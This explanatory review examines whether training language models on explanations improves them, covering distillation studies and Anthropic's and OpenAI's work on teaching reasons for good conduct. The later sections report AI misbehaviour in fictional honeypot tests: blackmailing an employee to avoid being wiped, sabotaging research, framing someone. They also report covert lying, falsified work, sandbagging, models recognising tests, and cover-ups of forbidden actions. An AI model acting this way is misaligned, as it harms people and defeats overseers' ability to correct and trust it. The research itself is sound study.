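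The student's mistakes seem to come from bad reasoning in its explanations. Zhu and colleagues collected 100 questions that the explanation-first student got wrong and the answer-only student got right. The explanation was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18 and only restated the question in 23. In the other two, the answer contradicted the explanation. In one illogical case, the question said that Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter because someone "wakes up late". The student wrote that this must be the other person, and wrongly chose Hunter.

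The counselling-feedback model failed in the opposite way, by stating a sound goal and then writing a reply that didn't follow it. Here the student followed its explanations, and they made its answers worse.

The training explanations seem to have been sound. GPT-4o checked 360 of them and flagged one as unhelpful, and a person overruled that judgment. A student model can evidently learn from good explanations and still write too many bad ones, as in the earlier break-even example.

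### Predicting the effect from a task's difficulty

Zhu and colleagues noticed that explanations helped most on hard tasks, and compared three measures of difficulty with the gain in accuracy. The length of GPT-3.5's explanations had almost no correlation with the gain (0.001), while the length of the untrained Llama-2's explanations had a correlation of 0.71. Accuracy after answer-only training was the best predictor, with a correlation of magnitude 0.93.

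The fitted line for length is

gain = 0.0029 × length − 0.5567

A gain of 0.01 is one percentage point. The line crosses zero at a length of about 192 (0.5567 / 0.0029). The paper doesn't give the unit, but it is probably characters, which would make the break-even length about 35 words. One table lists an average length of 231.3 for explanations in the word-meaning task, and the blank-text control for the same task used 55 tokens. That ratio is about four to one, which is normal for characters to tokens in English. The match is loose, though, because the ratio for the task about people is about seven to one.

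Length in the formula is the amount that an untrained Llama-2 writes about a task when its prompt contains three solved examples from other tasks. It stands for the task's difficulty, so the formula doesn't mean that a developer can help a student model by writing longer explanations.

The second formula, as printed, is

gain = 0.8031 × answer-only accuracy + 0.6730

This can't be right. It predicts a gain of at least 67 points on every task, and of 107 points where the answer-only student is right half the time. It also makes explanations most useful on the easiest tasks, the opposite of the trend that the paper describes. The authors plotted accuracy on a reversed axis, which may be how a minus sign went missing. With the sign restored, the line is

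gain = 0.6730 − 0.8031 × answer-only accuracy

and it crosses zero at about 84 percent. Explanations should help where an answer-only student scores below that, and hurt where it scores above.

Adding the answer-only accuracy to both sides gives the accuracy that the line predicts with explanations:

accuracy with explanations = 0.6730 + 0.1969 × answer-only accuracy

Accuracy with explanations hardly changes from task to task. A task with 20 percent answer-only accuracy rises to 71 percent, and one with 95 percent falls to 86. Writing an explanation seems to have made the student able to do hard tasks while adding a fairly steady rate of mistakes on easy ones.

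Both lines are rough guides. The four mathematics sets gained so much more than most other tasks that they heavily influence the slope. The strong correlation with accuracy is also partly built in, because the gain is calculated by subtracting that same accuracy, and a student that already scores 95 percent has little left to gain. Zhu and colleagues checked the lines on only two further tasks.

The harm itself was more consistent, persisting on some tasks when the team repeated six tasks with three other student models, the largest being Llama-2 13B, and when two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, wrote the explanations. Using prompts written by two other people didn't turn any loss into a gain, and neither did training on several tasks at once. But a search for better training settings cut the loss on QQP from 9.2 to 4.7 points and left the gain on GSM8K at 50.9. About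 half of the harm on QQP may therefore have come from unsuitable settings.

### Small students and long reasoning

The explanations in that study were a few sentences long. Reasoning models now write thousands of words before they answer, and small students often learn badly from these long explanations. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. The long solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview and the short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

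| Student | Parameters (billions) | Long reasoning | Short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 58.2 | 54.3 |

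Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short reasoning, and every larger one did better with long. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much alone, but *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with similar teachers and seven benchmarks. Its 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 32.3 with long reasoning and 37.8 with short, and a Llama student of the same size averaged 27.7 with long and 30.7 with short. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen, also tried on one benchmark, did slightly better with long reasoning.

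Both kinds of solution are explanations, so these results don't show that a small student would do better without any. Comparing a student's accuracy before and after training does show whether the training did harm. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 examples, Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters fell from 50 to 45 percent. The larger models recovered with more examples. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen was well above its starting accuracy after 16,000, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one was slightly above its own after 32,000. The smallest models were still below their starting accuracy after all 220,000 examples, with Gemma-3-1B down from 24 to 15 percent and Qwen2.5-0.5B down from 14 to 11.

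Luo and colleagues think that small student models pick up the style of long reasoning before they can reason well. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen answers that included reflection rose from under 5 percent to about 75 percent. Longer answers then leave more room for mistakes. If a student gets each step right 98 percent of the time and never corrects itself, a ten-step answer will be free of errors 82 percent of the time, and a fifty-step answer 36 percent. To test the idea, the team used arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, which need no special knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen's accuracy dropped by 30 percent, while its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that length caused the drop, since training changed the student in other ways too.

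Some small models trained on long solutions reach the length limit before they finish answering. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three student models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions from teacher models that ranged from long-winded to brief. Accuracy rose as the solutions got shorter, mostly because more answers ended before the limit. But the students scored lower than they had before this training in 41 of 54 settings, and even the briefest teacher's solutions made them worse in six of nine cases, so long reasoning can't be the only problem. Almost any further training on another model's text may weaken a small model already trained to follow instructions.

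### Strong teachers and unsuitable examples

A teacher's strength has a less consistent effect than the length of its reasoning. Li and colleagues also compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 16.9 with the large teacher and 20.4 with the small one, and the students with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters also scored higher with the small teacher. The paper's summary extends this finding to students with 3 billion parameters, but both students of that size scored slightly higher with the large teacher.

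*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* reports that DeepSeek-R1 was often a poor teacher for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and that a 4-billion-parameter teacher could be just as unsuitable for a 14-billion-parameter student. Its researchers found no simple rule for matching teacher and student by size. By contrast, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) concludes that the benefit of a much better teacher usually outweighs the difficulty of learning from it. However, a stronger teacher gave no reliable advantage on tasks where distillation itself helped little.

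The subject of the training examples can matter more than either. Boizard and colleagues trained student models with and without reasoning on 1.3 million general examples, and separately on 300,000 mathematical ones. The table shows the models' scores on general tasks with free-form answers, such as answering questions about a passage and following exact instructions.

| Student's parameters (billions) | General examples, answer only | General examples, with reasoning | Mathematical examples, answer only | Mathematical examples, with reasoning |
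|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.9 | 41.3 | 31.8 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 | 37.0 | 60.5 | 50.8 | 38.3 |
| 3 | 52.2 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 48.6 |
| 7 | 56.4 | 70.4 | 66.5 | 60.4 |
| 14 | 66.1 | 74.2 | 70.8 | 69.2 |

Even the smallest student gained 16.4 points from reasoning when it trained on plenty of general examples. But when the examples were mathematical, reasoning hurt students of every size on these tasks, and the smallest lost almost three-quarters of its score. Answer-only training on the same mathematics did not cause similar losses. The smallest student's score on free-form mathematics problems also fell from 14.5 to 9.2, which agrees with what Luo and colleagues found after training on a similar number of examples.

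A small model can therefore learn from explanations if it has enough of them and they concern the kind of task it will face. Small size isn't always a handicap, since critiques helped Anthropic's smaller models more than its large ones when they revised their replies. For a small dialogue model, these results favour training on explanations of dialogue over mathematical reasoning.

### What the extra words cost at use

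An explanation also takes time and computation every time the model answers. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the 13-billion-parameter student needed about 3.5 seconds per question without explanations and 60 seconds with them, though the 60 seconds probably includes the repeated sampling. Training time grew by only half, from 60 minutes to about 90.

Boizard and colleagues found that students trained on reasoning wrote about 7 times as much as answer-only students on free-form tasks and 10 to 15 times as much on multiple-choice ones. A developer could often get better answers by running a larger answer-only model with the same amount of computation. Reasoning was the better use of computation only on free-form tasks, and only in students with at least 7 billion parameters. Small students wasted the most computation, because wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones. Cutting off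 long answers didn't help, because the loss in accuracy cancelled out the saving in computation.

Shuffling the two kinds of example together was more promising. When reasoning made up 25 to 50 percent of the training set, students improved at mathematics and still answered briefly. Above 50 percent, they reasoned at length every time.

A goal explanation of a few dozen words takes much less compute to generate than these long chains. But if a chatbot hides the explanation, the seeker still has to wait for it before seeing a reply.

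### Where a supportive reply might fall

None of Zhu and colleagues' 18 tasks was open-ended dialogue, so the place of a supportive reply on their scale of difficulty can only be inferred. The explanation for the man whose brother has gone quiet is 187 characters long without its label, close to the break-even point of about 192. This closeness is little more than a coincidence, because the formula uses the length that an untrained Llama-2 would write.

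The accuracy line is more useful as a way to think about the problem. If the line held for replies, and experts found 60 percent of an answer-only model's replies acceptable, explanations would raise that share by about 19 points. If experts found 90 percent acceptable, explanations would lower the share by five points. This pattern would fit the small gain from rules of thumb.

A short reply to someone in distress probably falls between the tasks that explanations harmed and those they helped, where the effect is small and could go either way. It resembles the harmed tasks because it has no intermediate result to work out, and a student can easily write a goal that restates the message or would suit any conversation. But the model also has to compose an answer rather than pick a label, and free-form tasks gained more from reasoning in Boizard and colleagues' general training. *TextReasoningBench*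 (2026) found that reasoning didn't reliably help small models classify text, but helped more when the judgement was subjective.

The findings on long reasoning apply least to these dialogue systems. The models that wrote rules of thumb and support strategies were small enough for long reasoning to harm them, yet judges somewhat preferred both to versions that wrote only the reply. Each rule of thumb was one sentence and each strategy a single token, which left little room for mistakes to build up. The counselling-feedback model is at less risk, with 13 billion parameters and goal texts of a few dozen words.

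Conversations also differ in difficulty. A counselling team could have experts rate an answer-only model's replies, sort the conversations by rating, and then check whether explanations help only with the hard ones. Because a reply can be good or bad by chance, the team should sort the conversations using one set of replies and test the effect of explanations using another. If explanations helped only in the hard conversations, a chatbot could answer directly in the rest, which would avoid both the delay and the risk of an explanation leading to a worse reply.

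## Does training on reasons carry good conduct into new situations?

The counselling team based its case for including goals in its feedback partly on an experiment with people. Butler, Godbole and Marsh (2012), in *Explanation feedback is better than correct answer feedback*, had students read passages and answer questions about them. After each question, the students saw the correct answer, an explanation of it, or no feedback. Two days later they took a second test. Explanations worked no better than correct answers on repeated questions, but students who had read explanations did better on new questions, which required inferences from the same material.

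Earlier studies had found little benefit from explanations, but most of their final tests only repeated the original questions. Research on language models could have the same limitation, because nearly all the experiments described so far tested a model on the kind of task it had trained on. Such tests can miss a benefit that appears only in unfamiliar situations.

*Elaborated feedback and learning*, a study of 107 undergraduates, found that the effect of more detailed explanations on transfer varied with the format of the questions. Language models learn differently from people, so this result is a good reason to run the experiment on models, but we can't use it to predict the outcome.

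### Declining a temptation, with and without reasons

The closest such experiment on a dialogue assistant comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in Claude Sonnet 4 that appeared when it worked as an agent, acting through tools such as email. In one fictional test, the model learns that an employee who is about to wipe it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Two other tests give it the opportunity to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs, averaged over the three tests.

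The team generated about 10,000 transcripts of Claude in similar traps and used a judge model to remove any in which Claude gave in. It then made a second set with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the text that sets a model's role before a conversation starts. The best version of this instruction told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to people. Claude resisted the temptation in these transcripts too, but it more often reasoned about its ethics and values. The team deleted the instruction before training.

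| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the honeypot tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None added | 22 |
| Honeypots, declined (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| Honeypots, declined with more ethical reasoning (29 million) | 3 |
| The same, with more data (85 million) | 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million) | 1 |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of the replies | 19 |

Training on examples of good conduct alone removed 7 of the 22 points, and training on examples with more ethical reasoning removed 19. The amount of data doesn't explain the gap, since the team got similar results when it repeated part of the comparison with 8,000 transcripts in each set.

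In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a user who designs security for a power grid wants automatic defences to act more often without human approval. Claude declines to name a new threshold, explains why operators and perhaps regulators should decide, and suggests letting automation act alone only on small, reversible measures. Although these conversations are very different from the tests, 3 million tokens of them helped as much as 85 million tokens of honeypots.

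The team also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a much wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on honeypots didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, apparently even with the larger honeypot set that included ethical reasoning. So reasons given for one narrow kind of situation seem to have helped mainly in that situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. It was trained on honeypots and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

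### What changed along with the reasons

The honeypot comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of giving reasons. It compares more ethical reasoning with less, because the set without the extra instruction also contained reasons. In a published sample from that set, Claude refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The instruction may also have changed what Claude did. In a sample written with the instruction, Claude plans to document the problem and object through proper channels, which is better conduct than merely declining to cheat.

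The last row of the table suggests that including reasons does not by itself explain the drop in misbehaviour. Before the final rewrite, the advice already came from a model instructed to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Those replies presumably gave plenty of reasons, yet training on them lowered misbehaviour only from 22 to 19 percent. For the rewrite, Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and revised the reply to fit it. Most of the benefit came from this step, which could have improved the reasons, the advice itself or both.

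A student model can also pick up its teacher's habits from text that never displays them. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied why removing bad examples from training data often fails to remove the bad behaviour. A version of Google's Gemini resorted to blackmail in the same kind of fictional test, and they traced this largely to the teacher model that had written its training text. For some small groups of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses eliminated the blackmail, while dropping those prompts did not.

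If this also happens in Claude, it could explain why the first honeypot set helped so little. Claude wrote those transcripts, and the filter removed its lapses without changing the habits behind them. An instruction that made Claude behave better while writing transcripts could then have helped even if the model trained on them learned nothing from the stated reasons.

More varied training data can help even without added reasons. In another of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the training conversations contained harmful requests. The team left the requests unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Scores on the honeypot tests then improved somewhat faster during training.

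The team also trained models on invented articles about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Some of the stories describe a character's reasons for acting, but the team isn't sure this matters and thinks any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

A cleaner experiment would delete the sentences that give reasons from the successful transcripts and keep every action and recommendation. That would be easy for honeypots, where the model's final action makes sense without the reasons. It would be harder for the advice data, because good advice consists largely of explaining the considerations. The team could instead swap reasons between conversations that end in the same recommendation.

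### Learning to reason from written rules

OpenAI had trained models to reason about conduct more than a year earlier. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method behind o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it replies:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety examples.
2. Show it a request together with the relevant safety rules, and have it write its reasoning and a reply.
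3. Discard poor samples with a reward model that knows the rules, remove the rules from the prompts, and fine-tune on the rest.
4. Continue with reward training, using the same reward model.

If x is the request and s the rules, a teacher q produces the reasoning r and the reply y with both in view, and the student p has to produce them from the request alone:

(r, y) ~ q(r, y | x, s), with loss −log p(r, y | x)

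The student can lower this loss by learning what the rules contain and when they apply. Kutasov and colleagues' deleted instruction works the same way. In both cases s shapes the reply as well as the reasoning, so an answer-only control would have to keep the replies written with s present and train on −log p(y | x).

In OpenAI's main example, a user disguises a request with a letter-substitution cipher. The model decodes it, identifies that the user wants to make payments that the police can't trace, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI argues that earlier methods made models infer the rules from labelled examples. Constitutional AI, for instance, used its principles to produce training replies but left the principles out of the training text.

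o1 resisted attempts to trick it better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and it was also less prone to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI reports strong generalisation to safety situations unlike the training data. But these were finished products that differed in much besides their safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of learning the rules. o1 also reasons before each reply, which adds computation. Kutasov and colleagues had switched off the separate thinking stage in their advice and honeypot data, so the reasons there were part of what the user reads.

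In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had measured obedience to its own content policy, which is narrower than good conduct. If the rules are wrong or incomplete, a model that reasons carefully from them will still go wrong. He also pointed out that the tests used tricks designed for models that don't reason about policy, so new tricks aimed at the reasoning might work better.

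*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, compares training with and without reasons more directly. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but it often fails against unfamiliar attacks. The researchers had a model write reasoning that followed set guidelines, kept only samples that followed them and refused appropriately, and trained on both the reasoning and the refusal. The trained models resisted unfamiliar attacks significantly better. However, the model faces the same decision in every attack, whether to refuse, so the change from training is much smaller than the change from giving advice to acting as an agent.

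A follow-up to OpenAI's work tested models in situations further from their training. According to a summary of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, researchers taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason from rules against covert actions such as lying, falsifying work or deliberately underperforming, then tested them on 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. Covert actions fell sharply but didn't stop. Part of the drop probably came from the models detecting that they were being tested, which would make the improvement smaller in real use.

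Later training to make the models more capable also reduced the benefit. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further reward training, but they used only harmlessness tasks, which are likely to reinforce good conduct. A developer who adds a new skill after training on reasons should therefore test conduct again.

### Why good conduct may stay where it was taught

By May 2026, Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. But that December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update mentions cyber exploits by Claude and other AI systems against real people and systems, as well as attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Training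 on reasons could have helped and still left such gaps, since Kutasov and colleagues tested only a limited set of situations.

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model reverts to behaviour learned in its initial general training in situations that its safety training barely covers. When an AI faces a dramatic dilemma, that behaviour may come from science fiction. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) similarly attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model.

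A different name can be enough to put a model in a situation its training didn't cover. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a honeypot test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe. A company that gives its support chatbot a new name and personality can't assume the chatbot will still behave as it was trained to.

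Written reasons may also become a weaker guide to behaviour. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model could learn to write admirable reasons while its behaviour depends on something it doesn't write down.

Other research is more encouraging about transfer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery. Across ten faults, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This suggests that good conduct can carry over when developers look for methods that make it do so, but the agents selected methods by their safety scores and didn't isolate the effect of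 explanations.

### Smaller models

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet and Haiku models, and they caution that other developers' models may respond differently. Results from smaller models are mixed. *Beyond SFT* (2025) fine-tuned compact reasoning models, including one with 7 billion parameters, on several published safety-reasoning datasets and tested them with many kinds of harmful requests. Only STAR-1 made the models consistently safer. Two other datasets, SafeChain and R2D-R1, did little for safety or reduced it, and they lowered scores on reasoning tasks far below their starting level.

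All of these sets contain reasons for safe behaviour, so their quality or their fit with the student must matter a great deal. The researchers blame noisy data, and found that reward training improved safety more reliably without needing example answers to copy. But they compared their results with the model before training, which doesn't show whether the same safe replies would have done better or worse without the reasoning.

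Training a model to reason at length about another subject doesn't by itself teach it the values behind good conduct. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) trained a model on long, reflective solutions to mathematics problems and then tested its safety. Some safety scores fell slightly, and one rose, on a set of questions that the researchers think rewards deeper reflection.

The counselling-feedback model's test conversations came from the same collection as its training data. Nobody has shown whether its goal texts help with a kind of distress that the collection rarely covers. To find out, the team could remove every conversation about one problem, such as bereavement, from the training data, train one version with goal texts and one without, and compare the two on the removed conversations. Transcripts from a different service would be a harder test, because the seekers would write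 differently and the helpers would make different mistakes.
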